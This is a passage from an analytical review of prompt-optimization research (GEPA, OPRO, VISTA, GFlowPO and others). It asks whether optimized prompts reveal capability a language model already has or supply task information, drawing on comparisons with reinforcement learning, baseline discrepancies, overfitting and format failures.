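TextGrad received the same written feedback as GEPA but gained half as much, so the feedback alone doesn't explain GEPA's lead. GEPA writes instructions without solved examples. In 2024, examples usually helped more than instructions, and Agrawal and colleagues attribute the change mainly to newer models, which are better at following instructions and reflecting on their own output.

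The gains are very uneven. For Qwen3 8B, HotpotQA, HoVer and PUPA account for five sixths of GEPA's total gain. Each uses a chain of calls with its own conventions, which the seed prompts explain little. For example, the seed prompt for HotpotQA's second search only names the input fields and the output field. A capable newcomer would have to be told that this search should look for what the first one missed. IFBench's test questions contain kinds of requirements that don't occur in the training data, so whatever GEPA learned about particular requirements was of limited use there, and Qwen3 8B gained only 1.7 points.

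One would expect this pattern if the prompts mostly supply information about the task. It is also compatible with a weaker claim, that Qwen3 8B could already write good search queries but the prompt had to specify which ones the task required. If so, the prompt added instructions about the pipeline and revealed the model's existing skill at carrying them out.

### How fair is the comparison with reinforcement learning?

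GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six benchmarks. In the version of their paper published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Agrawal and colleagues report a lead of 6 percentage points on average and up to 19. They also say that GEPA used up to 35 times fewer rollouts. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO ran for 24,000. Including the rollouts it used after finding its best prompt, GEPA averaged 3,936 per benchmark, about a sixth of GRPO's total.

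The two methods didn't receive the same information. GRPO learned from scores alone, so a failed search for documents counted as a low number and nothing else. GEPA could read which documents were missing. A sentence can convey a convention of the pipeline at once, while a score conveys it only through many trials. It makes sense, then, that the two methods did well in different places:

| Average gain for Qwen3 8B | GRPO | GEPA |
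|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, IFBench, HoVer and PUPA | 2.3 | 12.4 |
| AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math | 6.6 | 4.0 |

Mathematics tasks need less explanation, and written feedback has no advantage there. Wahi lists efficient use of samples, the quality of the feedback and the range of behaviour a method can reach as separate explanations for results like GEPA's. Only the last bears on capability, and comparing methods with different budgets and feedback doesn't isolate it.

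The comparison also depends on how well the reinforcement learning worked. For the main results, the researchers used a version of GRPO that saves resources by training only a small set of added weights. They found a similar gap when they repeated the comparison with full training on a simplified HoVer task. But in the later paper *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers, including Agrawal as a lead author, write that prompt optimization alone typically can't match the gains from updating the weights.

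Their own method alternates between the two. GEPA revises a small group of prompts, reinforcement learning trains the weights for a few steps with those prompts in place, and the cycle starts again. Tiwari's team fitted curves to the scores during training to estimate where each method would level off:

| Task | Reinforcement learning alone | Combined with GEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output of code | 43.0 | 47.4 |
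| Mathematics | 46.4 | 49.2 |
| Hard HoVer claims | 17.3 | 25.0 |

The combined method also outperformed GEPA alone. It reached the same scores with less change to the model, whose predictions drifted up to 70% less from the original's. The researchers attribute this to the prompts carrying task-specific information that training would otherwise have to write into the weights. This is good evidence that a prompt can replace some training, at least for information that can be written as instructions.

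### What it would mean for prompt search to rival training

GEPA's results can support opposite conclusions, depending on what one thinks training does. If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at using what it already has, and a prompt can achieve the same, then both bring out existing abilities. But on the ordinary view that training teaches, a prompt that produces the same improvement must have taught the model as well.

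Each argument depends on an assumption about what reinforcement learning does, and researchers disagree about that. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* describes two camps. The first points out that reinforcement learning can only reward a correct solution that the model has already produced. The paper sides with the second, which holds that training on small steps can produce long chains of reasoning that were missing before. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it solves the whole problem in about 3% of runs. If training raises each step to 95%, it solves the problem in about 60% of runs. One can describe this improvement as a new ability to solve the problem or as a more reliable use of ten old abilities.

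A common way of testing between the camps is to sample many answers per question. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If the chance of success on a single run is p and the runs are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with p = 2% will usually fail on one attempt but has a 98% chance of at least one success in 200, whereas a model with p = 0 never succeeds. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), if single-run accuracy rises while pass@k for large k stays level or falls, training has only shifted probability towards solutions the model could already reach. If the trained model solves problems that the original can't solve with the same large number of samples, its reasoning capacity has grown. Several studies have found that pass@k falls after standard reinforcement learning, which supports the first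 camp, but the paper argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can overcome this limit.

The same test would work for prompts. One could run the seed prompt 200 times on each question that Qwen3 8B answers correctly only with GEPA's prompt. GEPA's published scores are averages per benchmark, so we can't tell from them whether GEPA and GRPO improved on the same questions. On HotpotQA, GRPO gained only one point, so there is hardly any training effect to compare with the prompt's.

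The size of a gain also doesn't show whether the prompt taught the model anything. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse, looking for an instruction that would make OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini do as badly as possible on AIME-2025 while still stating the task correctly. The search added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and the score fell from 76% to 10%. In most of its responses, the model copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in. Switching back to the plain prompt gains 66 points, more than twice the largest gain in GEPA's tables, even though the plain prompt contains no mathematics.

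## Controlled tests of when a better prompt raises the score

The gain from a better prompt depends as much on the baseline prompt as on the engineered one, and researchers usually choose both. One solution is to use a baseline that other people set. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a public leaderboard that typically gives every model the same fixed prompt. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, reran seven HELM benchmarks on six models to measure how much that prompt had lowered the scores.

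### What a leaderboard's plain prompt misses

The HELM prompt they started from is zero-shot and doesn't ask for reasoning. They compared it with the same instruction in DSPy's template, with a version that also asked for step-by-step reasoning, and with prompts from two optimizers. One optimizer was MIPROv2. The other, BFRS, tries random sets of examples from the model's own successful runs. These are the averages over all models and benchmarks:

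| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| HELM's prompt | 60.5 |
| The same instruction in DSPy's template | 61.4 |
| The same, with a request to reason first | 66.2 |
| Prompts from the two optimizers | 66.3 |

Asking the models to reason added 4.8 points, and the optimizers added only 0.1 more, although their prompts were over 1,700 tokens longer than HELM's. Aali's team also tried GEPA on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For four of the six models, GEPA's prompt scored lower than simply asking the model to reason.

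The best prompt for each model scored an average of 6.1 points higher than HELM's prompt. Choosing the best prompt by its test score inflates that figure slightly, but asking the model to reason accounts for 5.7 points without any such selection. The gains ranged from 2.3 points for OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before answering even when not asked to, to 12.6 points for Qwen3 4B, the smallest model.

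Because the gains were uneven, the order of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On MedCalc-Bench, where the model has to calculate a value from a patient's notes, o3-mini led Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% with HELM's prompt. With the best prompt for each, Claude scored 35.3% and o3-mini 34.7%. The leaderboard made Claude look much worse at medical calculation, but nearly all of the gap arose because only o3-mini worked through the calculations with HELM's prompt.

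Another test on MedCalc-Bench kept the instructions and examples the same and switched reasoning on or off. Qwen3 4B averaged 8.7% without reasoning and 21.7% with it, while GPT-4o averaged 19.9% without it and 26.8% with it. Without reasoning, GPT-4o scored on average less than two points higher with the two optimized prompts than with HELM's prompt, so solved examples alone did little here.

This is good evidence that the leaderboard understated what the models could do, at least when they can write out their reasoning, because a request to reason gives them no medical or mathematical information. The study's main limitation is that it capped answers at fewer than 200 tokens, so it tested only short reasoning. For newer models that reason by default, o3-mini's small gain is probably the better guide.

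### Two baselines for one model

Even the score with a plain prompt can vary a lot between studies. Agrawal and colleagues reported 27.3% for Qwen3 8B on the competition mathematics of AIME-2025 before any optimization. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, tested the same model with an unoptimized prompt on the same benchmark and reported 47.3%. The other benchmarks help to narrow down the cause:

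| Qwen3 8B, unoptimized | Original GEPA tests | Later audit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 40.3 | −2.0 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 38.6 | +1.7 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 33.7 | −1.7 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 81.6 | +0.7 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 47.3 | +20.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 65.0 | +16.3 |

Chance can't explain the AIME difference. If both scores come from five attempts at each of 30 problems, the standard error of the difference is at most

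√(2 × 0.25 / 150) ≈ 5.8 points

and the gap is more than three times that. The two mathematics benchmarks also moved together while the other four hardly changed.

Neither paper explains the gap, but the pattern suggests that the cause is a setting that mostly affects long answers. Agrawal's team limited the model to 16,384 tokens throughout. Qwen3 8B can use thousands of tokens on a competition problem, and a cut-off answer counts as wrong. A higher limit in the audit, or a different setting for the model's reasoning mode, would raise both mathematics scores without changing the others. This is a guess, and Chen's statement that the audit reused the original implementations and default settings is some evidence against it. GPT-4.1 mini's AIME score fell instead, from 49.3% to 40.0%, but that difference is small enough to be chance.

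The 20 points exceed what GEPA gained on AIME in either paper (4.7 points in the first and 12.0 in the second). Mixing scores from the two papers could therefore create or hide an entire prompt gain. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) reports new runs of GEPA and of its own method with Qwen3 8B, but copies the unoptimized scores from the original GEPA paper. Its comparison between the two optimizers is fair, but their gains over the unoptimized prompt could include differences in the setup.

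A baseline score can also change from one day to the next. Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, gave Alibaba's qwen3.8-flash the same 931-character prompt on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and got 87.3% one day and 65.0% two days later. They attribute the drop to a change by the provider, since the model later went back to answering as before. They also found that a commercial gateway passed requests to a different model during outages. If a study measured the baseline before such a drop and a new prompt after it, a prompt with no effect would appear to cause a large loss. Yang and Li therefore compare prompts only within the same day and check which model answered each call.

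### How much machinery does a gain need?

Chen's audit was mainly a test of which parts of an optimizer produce its gains. Chen removed GEPA's reading of failed runs and its varied pool of candidates, and kept roughly what APE did in 2022. In the resulting method, the model repeatedly writes a prompt from a few random solved examples, and the program keeps the one that scores best on a fixed set of 15 to 50 validation questions.

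The same model writes the prompts and answers the questions. The solved examples only inspire the prompt and don't go into it unless the model copies them. With GPT-4.1 mini, the test scores were:

| Benchmark | Unoptimized | GEPA | Propose and keep the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 65.0 | 59.0 |
| IFBench | 48.1 | 49.8 | 51.5 |
| HoVer | 40.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 90.1 | 94.1 |
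| AIME-2025 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8 | 64.2 | 59.5 |
| Average | 50.2 | 61.1 | 61.1 |

The two methods tied on average, and the simple one used 55% fewer rollouts. With Qwen3 8B, the simple method scored 62.1% and GEPA scored 62.5%. GEPA was clearly ahead on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math, so the tie on average doesn't mean the methods are interchangeable.

The HoVer result makes the simple method look better than it should. Its first run on HoVer used 620 rollouts and scored only 45.7%, so Chen gave it about as many rollouts as GEPA had and reported the new score. With the first score, the average would have been 59.6%. But on the other five benchmarks, the simple method needed only about a fifth of GEPA's rollouts. Each result also comes from a single run, which is too little to rank methods that differ by a point or two.

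On HotpotQA, extra rollouts closed most of the simple method's gap with GEPA for GPT-4.1 mini, where it reached 63.7%, but not for Qwen3 8B. GEPA's written feedback about missing documents may explain its lead there, but the audit removed several parts of GEPA at once, so it didn't isolate the feedback's effect.

Most of the average gain evidently doesn't need elaborate engineering, though it still needs labelled examples and a score. On HotpotQA, the simple method chose among 20 candidate prompts. That choice conveys at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, so the scores supplied very little information about the task. All other information in the winning prompt came from the model's own knowledge and the solved examples it saw. The result weakens the claim that an optimizer's machinery adds the ability, but it leaves open how much the examples add, since they can carry information about a task's conventions.

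An experiment by Agrawal's team helps to separate knowledge of the task from tricks that suit one model. The team gave GPT-4.1 mini the prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B, without changing them. The average gain was 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimized on GPT-4.1 mini itself. HotpotQA, HoVer and PUPA, the three tasks with the most task-specific conventions, accounted for almost nine tenths of the 9.0 points. On LiveBench-Math, the Qwen3 prompt raised the score by only 1.1 points.

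GEPA's prompts probably helped mainly by explaining the task, because prompts that mainly worked around Qwen's quirks shouldn't have helped another company's model so much. An explanation of how a search pipeline works is useful to any model that has to work in it. On those three tasks, this fits the view that the prompts added something the models lacked better than the view that they revealed existing capability, though both models already needed the skill to follow the explanation.

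A person can often write that explanation too. *MAGE* (2026) reports that well-designed fixed prompts beat every reflective optimizer in its tests when only 30 training examples were available.

### How often does optimization help?

In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six optimization methods three times each on four tasks with Anthropic's Claude Haiku. Of the 72 runs, 49% ended below the zero-shot score. Results were even worse with Amazon's Nova Lite. On one task, however, all six methods beat the zero-shot score, by up to 6.8 points.

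About 35 runs across the four tasks scored below zero-shot. If none of those were among the 18 runs on the favourable task, they make up about 65% of the 54 runs on the other three. A prompt that makes no real difference would score below zero-shot about half the time, so the optimizers probably did some harm on those three tasks.

Other studies found gains more often. In *LangProBe* (2025), a benchmark of language-model programs, the optimizers' median relative gains on Llama models ranged from 6.3% to 18.1%. The largest gains exceeded 80%, but some scores fell. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026), a preregistered study, reports no gain on the test questions in 17 of 54 runs.

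Thirteen of those 17 runs were on IFEval, a test of following instructions, where the starting prompt already scored 90.8%. Optimization raised scores substantially on the two question-answering tasks, where 90.4% and 99.5% of answers from the starting prompt had failed a strict format check. Whether optimization helps seems to depend more on what is wrong with the starting prompt than on which optimizer is used.

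Some gains disappear because they were never real. An optimizer that tries many prompts on the same validation questions will usually find one that scores well by luck. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimate the size of this effect. If k candidates are all truly no better than the starting prompt, the best of them will still appear to gain about

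(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

where n is the number of validation questions and σ is how much the difference between the two prompts' scores varies from question to question. When they ran GEPA on HotpotQA with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, there were 100 questions and 9 candidates, and σ was 0.181. That gives

(0.181 / 10) × √(2 ln 9) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points

GEPA's best prompt gained 1.3 points in validation, well within what luck could produce, and lost 0.8 points on the test. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the same formula estimates that luck could produce a gain of 3.4 points. GEPA gained 6.0 points there in validation and 4.4 on the test. The formula is only a rough guide because it treats the candidate prompts as independent, although each is usually a revision of another.

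Larger gains can also fail to carry over to test questions. SkillOpt, an optimizer that edits a document of advice for the model, raised Qwen3.8-27B's HotpotQA score by 15.6 points on the questions it used for selection but lowered it by 3.2 points on the test questions.

The opposite mistake is to give the optimizer the test questions. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), an optimizer working with GPT-5 on a legal benchmark raised the number of correct answers from 44 to 47 out of 64 when the test questions were held out, and to 61 when it received those questions as feedback. GPT-5's weights were the same both times, and most of the gain from 44 to 61 came from access to the test questions.

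In one run from the same study, a new prompt for GPT-4o-mini corrected six of 42 answers and spoiled four others, for a net gain of two questions, or 4.8 points. Running another prompt twice unchanged altered one answer. A small net gain can thus hide a larger number of changes in both directions, and the losses are hard to reconcile with the idea that the new prompt simply uncovered more of what the model could do.

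### Missing knowledge, too little room and the wrong format

Yang and Li sort the causes of a low score into three kinds: the model lacks the knowledge, it runs out of room to answer, or it misreads the instructions or answers in the wrong format. They argue that a better prompt can fix only the third kind.

The test for missing knowledge used a subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, chosen so that qwen3.8-flash answered about 10% correctly. Five optimized or hand-written prompts did no better than the zero-shot prompt, with two or three correct answers out of 30 each. A second round with 100 questions found no significant difference between GEPA and zero-shot. GEPA had added rules about chemical notation and physics to the prompt in response to failures, but these rules didn't help on the test questions.

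The result was the same on 190 GPQA-Diamond questions. Five methods scored between 85.3% and 86.8%, and GEPA ran for 28 rounds without accepting a revision.

If better prompts reveal capability a model already has, they should not help with facts missing from its weights, and these results fit that prediction. But Yang and Li's main evidence that the knowledge was missing is that the prompts failed, which is a little circular. A direct check would add the relevant fact to the prompt for each failed question. If the model still answered incorrectly, the problem would be reasoning rather than missing knowledge.

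The samples are also small. The main experiments, on financial analysis, contracts and mathematics, used 5 questions to develop the prompt, 8 to choose it and 20 to test it. With 30 questions and a 10% success rate, the standard error is about 5.5 points, so the first round on Humanity's Last Exam could easily have missed a gain of that size. The GPQA result is more reliable, but the model already answered seven out of eight questions correctly.

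GEPA also raised the score of OpenAI's gpt-6 on the financial task by about 14 points, where more restricted kinds of search had found no improvement. Part of the gain came from including a reconstruction of the scoring rubric in the prompt, but most of it seems to have come from clearer instructions. A better prompt may therefore exist even when one optimizer fails to find it.

Yang and Li tested the effect of leaving a model too little room to answer by limiting qwen3.8-flash to 150 tokens. Its score fell to 0.15 out of 1, and it stayed at the lowest score the grader gives under all six methods of improving the prompt. The model was set to reason before answering, so it probably ran out of tokens before it reached an answer.

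A better prompt can help more when the token limit is less severe. Giummarra's team allowed 4,096 tokens for each MATH-500 problem, including hidden reasoning. GEPA raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 82.8% to 90.4%. Its prompt told DeepSeek to output only the final answer after reasoning, and the average output fell from 1,104 tokens to 727.

The researchers then examined 18 math problems that had gone from wrong to right under the new prompt. The original failures came from the token limit or the answer format, and the new prompt hadn't corrected the reasoning in any of them. This is some of the most direct evidence that prompting gains reveal capability a model already had, because the researchers checked individual answers instead of inferring the cause from a total score.

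The cause of Qwen's gain is less clear. With the new prompt, the model solved 22 problems that it had failed with the old one and failed 3 that it had solved. The same number of calls timed out with both prompts. Output also became shorter, so the token limit could again explain part of the gain, but some of the reasoning may have improved too.

On HotpotQA, GEPA didn't help either model, and with Qwen it returned the starting prompt. In the original GEPA study, by contrast, HotpotQA scores rose by 20 points for Qwen3 8B and 31 for GPT-4.1 mini. Both studies drew questions from the same dataset, but the original system had to search Wikipedia in several steps, while Giummarra's team gave the model ten paragraphs that already included the two it needed, so the prompt didn't have to explain a search procedure. It looks as though GEPA's biggest gain came from explaining the pipeline, although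 Giummarra's team also used newer models, which could account for some of the difference.

Format problems can be much larger than these. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), GPT-4o scored 0% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, both without a system prompt and with a carefully written one. The grading program expected answers in JSON, a structured text format. GPT-4o wrote ordinary prose without the prompt, and with the prompt it wrapped the JSON in formatting marks that the program couldn't read. After an optimizer detected the marks and added an instruction to leave them out, the score rose to 95.2%.

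This instruction clearly did not teach GPT-4o arithmetic. The 95-point gain is more than ten times Medprompt's 8.8 points, but we learn less about the model from it. A large gain over a very low baseline is a reason to suspect the grading first.

### A starting prompt that traps the optimizer

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection in the Dark*, describe a similar failure that an optimizer made worse. When they started GEPA from its official prompt for GSM8K, which they found to be defective, accuracy fell from 23.8% to 13.5%.

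The paper's own optimizer, VISTA, reached 87.6% from the same starting prompt. GEPA reads the failed runs and rewrites the prompt in a single step, so it keeps no record of the suspected cause. VISTA first lists several possible causes, labels each one, and tests them side by side on small batches of questions. It also occasionally restarts from a random point, which helps if the original prompt was poor.

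This is the clearest case of an obstacle hiding an ability, because neither the plain test nor an optimizer revealed it. Someone who saw only GEPA's result would conclude that the model could solve about one school problem in seven, even with an optimized prompt. With the right prompt, it solved almost seven in eight. A general instruction doesn't contain the solutions to problems the optimizer hasn't seen, so the model must already have been able to do the mathematics, perhaps with more written reasoning than the defective prompt allowed.

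A failed prompt search also proves little about whether a model has a capability. On Harding and Sharadin's account, some conditions for success need only exist, and VISTA found them where GEPA hadn't.

### When worked examples help with only one kind of problem

Planning experiments from 2024 suggest the opposite. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on Blocksworld, a puzzle about moving blocks, one at a time, into specified stacks. They varied how general the worked examples in the prompt were. Some demonstrated a procedure that solves any Blocksworld problem, while others covered only a narrow type, such as building a single stack from blocks that all start on the table.

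The chain-of-thought prompts helped substantially only when the examples closely matched the type of problem. Even then, the benefit faded as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. If the prompts had brought out a general ability to plan, the general procedure should have helped too. It seems more likely that the models copied a pattern from the prompt, which supports the view that the prompts added capability rather than revealing it.

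The decline with taller stacks is limited evidence that the model lacks a general method, because unreliable execution would also lower scores. A model that follows the right procedure but gets each step right only 95% of the time would complete a 4-step plan in 81% of cases and a 20-step plan in 36%. Unreliable execution is a harder way to explain the failure of the general examples, because that failure also affected small problems.

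Later in 2024, the same three researchers reported that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 standard Blocksworld problems without examples in the prompt. It solved 52.8% on a version that replaces the names of the actions and objects with unrelated words. The two versions have the same logic, so the wording still mattered a great deal. As with Medprompt, o1-preview's success doesn't show that GPT-4 could have planned with a better prompt, because the two models have different weights.

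General advice is sometimes useful, however. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) analysed 2,095 prompt revisions made by DSPy across 11 benchmarks. On tasks that require a sequence of steps, such as joining the last letters of several words, revisions that told the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with gains of about 6 points. Revisions that added redundant or irrelevant material were associated with losses of about the same size.

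Only these two of the 60 associations between a kind of revision and a kind of task remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The study is also observational, and optimizers tend to make several changes at once. Still, advice to check one's work contains no information about last letters, so this gain fits the view that prompts reveal existing capability better than the Blocksworld results do. The better explanation can evidently differ between tasks that both look like step-by-step reasoning.

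### ARC-AGI-3 on two setups

A recent case involves the program around the model as well as the prompt. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test of whether a model can work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

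The adapted setup raised the score by 29.7 points, but the two scores alone aren't enough to tell what in the setup produced the gain. A setup like this can determine how the model receives each observation, how much of its earlier reasoning it keeps and how it sends its next move. If the standard setup discarded notes the model needed, keeping them removed an obstacle, and the 100% is the better measure of the model. Hints about how the environments work would instead give the model information about the task, and a program that planned some of the moves would do part of the task for it. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to start from the adapted setup, undo one change at a time and rerun the same model after each.

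## What the winning prompts contain

Reading an optimized prompt shows what it gave the model. Some winning prompts are only a few words long, while others fill a page with rules or with knowledge that the optimizer collected from manuals, graders and training questions. The more task information a prompt contains, the more of the gain could come from that information rather than from capability the model already had, although the model may not use much of it.

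### Phrases with no mathematics in them

The best-known short phrases come from OPRO, the optimizer that shows a model its earlier scores. Yang and colleagues used it to find instructions for Google's PaLM 2-L on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. The table puts the winners next to two older phrases, with the longer ones cut short:

| Instruction | Who or what wrote it | Score |
|---|---|---|
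| None | | 34.0 |
| "Let's work this out in a step by step way…" | APE | 58.8 |
| "Let's think step by step." | Human researchers | 71.8 |
| "Let's combine our numerical command and clear thinking…" | OPRO with GPT-4 | 74.5 |
| "A little bit of arithmetic and a logical approach…" | OPRO with GPT-3.5 | 78.5 |
| "Break this down." | OPRO with PaLM 2-L | 79.9 |
| "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | OPRO with PaLM 2-L tuned to follow instructions | 80.2 |

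The instruction "Break this down" raised the score by 46 points compared with no instruction, which is about 600 more correct answers on a test of roughly 1,300 questions. Three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 carry at most 3 × log₂ 50,000 ≈ 47 bits, and the same three words accompanied every question. They can't contain the solutions to 600 problems, or even a short lesson in arithmetic. The skill must have come from the weights, and writing out the reasoning provided the extra computation.

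The model that answered the questions was the pre-trained PaLM 2-L, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Such a model continues a text, so without a phrase to start it off, it may often have gone straight to an answer. The best phrases also did as well as few-shot prompts with written-out solutions. If PaLM 2-L had lacked a method for these problems, worked solutions should have helped it more than advice to take a deep breath. This is about the strongest evidence there is that gains from prompting reveal capability a model already had.

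It is hard to predict which phrase will work. APE's phrase and the human one mean nearly the same thing, but APE's scored 2.3 points higher on InstructGPT and 13 points lower on PaLM 2-L. The standard error of a score on 1,300 questions is about 1.3 points, so the gap on PaLM 2-L seems too large to be noise.

An arbitrary phrase can still bring out a real ability, so the arbitrariness of the winning phrases isn't evidence against the view that prompts reveal capability a model already had. But it does make any single phrase a poor measure of what a model can do. A researcher who tried only APE's phrase would have put PaLM 2-L at 58.8%, at least 21 points too low. Yang and colleagues found that OPRO's instructions also raised scores on other benchmarks of the same kind, so the phrases seem to be more specific to the model than to the questions.

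Longer prompts can also contain very little that is new to the model. *GFLOWPO* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents an optimizer that trains a small language model to write prompts for another model, whose weights stay fixed. Its winning prompt for the AIME mathematics competition is a full paragraph of exam advice, which recommends modular arithmetic for number theory, similar figures for geometry, and watching for telescoping series. The prompt doesn't explain any of these techniques, so it is useful only to a model that can already use them.

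A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 averaged 50.5% on AIME-2025 with GFlowPO's prompts and 40% to 47% with prompts from six other optimizers. The competition has only 30 problems, so some of that lead could be chance.

### Rules for a search pipeline

GEPA's prompts for HotpotQA contain real information about the task. The system searches Wikipedia with the user's question and summarises what it finds. It then writes a second query, summarises the new results and answers. With GEPA's prompts, GPT-4.1 mini's score rose from 38.0% to 69.0%.

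In the winning prompt for the second query that Agrawal and colleagues published, six numbered parts replace the seed prompt's single line. The main contents are:

| Content | What it does |
|---|---|
| The first search already used the original question | Clarifies the goal |
| The new query has to find documents that the first search missed | Clarifies the goal |
| The output should contain only the query | Clarifies the goal |
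| Don't rephrase the question or repeat what the summary already covers | Gives a strategy |
| Look for a broader or related subject that the summary hints at | Gives a strategy |
| If the summary covers a song and the question is about its album, search for the album | Gives a strategy through an example |
| If the summary covers one parish and the question is about the region, search for the region, as in "Madeira archipelago population in 2011" | Carries over details of a specific item |

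The lines about the goal describe this particular pipeline, so GPT-4.1 mini could not have learned them from general training. It might have guessed some of them from the names of the inputs, but a capable newcomer would want to know them before starting. They support the reading that the prompt added information the model lacked, although they are only a few sentences.

It is less clear whether the model already had the strategy. A librarian would know to search for the album when the song's page doesn't name it, and GPT-4.1 mini could perhaps have worked this out from the goal alone. Running the system with only the lines about the goal would test this. If the score stayed near 69%, the model already had the strategy.

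The details about Madeira almost certainly don't matter. They can't help with a test question unless it's about Madeira's population, so they only illustrate the rule.

GEPA's prompt for the final answer contains three solved examples and conventions about the form of answers, such as giving a nickname alone instead of a sentence. In one example, the question is what type of company Zipcar is, and the correct answer is "car-sharing company". These conventions matter when a grader compares the answer with a short reference answer. The prompt also includes an instruction to use "trusted knowledge from your training" when the summaries are incomplete or seem wrong. This instruction adds no facts, so any improvement it brings comes from what the model learned in training.

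Examples can convey the same strategy without stating it. MIPROv2's prompt for the second query includes an example question about which league a footballer's team plays in. The first summary gives the team but not the league, so the example query asks for the league. When Agrawal and colleagues limited MIPROv2 to instructions, it scored 38.0% on HotpotQA, the same as the seed prompts. With examples as well, it scored 58.0%. GPT-4.1 mini evidently needed information about the task, which either examples or a well-written explanation could supply.

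### Rules for hiding private information

In the privacy task, PUPA, a trusted model rewrites a user's request so that a more powerful outside model can help without seeing private details. The trusted model then uses the outside model's reply to answer the user. The score combines answer quality with how little private information leaked.

The seed prompt for the rewriting step has two sentences, which ask for a privacy-preserving request and explain that the outside model may help without learning private information. Agrawal and colleagues also published several prompts from the search that led to GPT-4.1 mini's winning prompt, with their validation scores:

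| Prompt | Score | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 82.3 | |
| First revision shown | 91.0 | A list of what to hide (names, places, dates, links), and advice to generalise details while keeping the purpose of the request |
| Second | 94.4 | Advice for different kinds of request, and examples such as replacing a course code with "an interdisciplinary health minor" |
| Third | 94.7 | Advice on clients and internal company matters, and more examples |

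Most of the gain came from a clearer goal and a general strategy. The first revision, which introduced both, accounts for 8.7 of the 12.4 points gained and contains hardly any details from training requests. The later versions contain many such details but gained much less, partly because there was less room for improvement by then.

GPT-4.1 mini could surely already recognise a person's name as private. But the seed prompt didn't specify how strict to be, for example whether a city's name counts as private, or whether a detail must be removed or can just be blurred. The answer varies between organisations, as with the hospital's coding rule in the invented example. So the winning prompt supplied a policy, and the model used its own skill to rewrite requests to fit it.

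A policy like this seems easier to convey through instructions than through examples. MIPROv2 scored 91.9% on the privacy task with instructions alone, but only 83.4% with both instructions and examples. On HotpotQA, it scored higher with both.

GEPA's final version also quotes some details as examples of what to remove, including a software system called Yoda and a person's full name, even though the prompt is meant to protect privacy. These details, like the line about Madeira, can't help with anyone else's request. GEPA left the system's other prompt unchanged, so the whole improvement on the test questions, from 78.6% to 96.5%, came from rewriting this one.

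### Examples disguised as instructions

A prompt can work differently from how its wording suggests. Agrawal and colleagues cite *Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2024), in which optimized instructions helped mainly through "quasi-exemplars", text within the instruction that works like solved examples. GEPA's prompts more often contain explicit rules.

Quasi-exemplars still appear in winning prompts, however. The winning GFlowPO prompt for SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, begins with a request to write an output based on the hypothesis. It then gives four solved items and breaks off partway through a fifth, probably because prompts were limited to 150 tokens. The opening request gives the model almost no information, but the solved items show that the possible answers include "yes" and "maybe".

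Cho and colleagues report these scores for Google's Gemma 7B:

| Test | Manual prompt | Few-shot prompt | GFlowPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 47.0 | 67.9 | 78.6 |
| RTE (a similar test) | 64.0 | 79.8 | 82.0 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 89.1 | 66.2 | 93.0 |
| Average of six tests | 65.2 | 72.8 | 78.7 |

On SNLI, ordinary few-shot examples account for 21 of the 32 points that GFlowPO gained over the manual prompt. The optimizer may have gained the other 11 by finding better examples or by combining examples with an instruction. On SST-2, few-shot examples scored 23 points lower than the manual prompt, so examples don't always help. The winning SST-2 prompt also contains solved reviews, but it starts with an instruction that makes fairly clear when to answer yes or no.

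Some of the winning instructions are wrong. On a subtraction task, Gemma 7B scored 100% with an instruction to subtract the numbers and then take away another 8. The same prompt included a correct example, in which 84 and 16 give 68. On a word-sorting task, the model scored 91.5% with an instruction to swap the first two words of each list. Gemma evidently wasn't just following these rules. It probably relied on the examples, or recognised a familiar task and did it correctly anyway.

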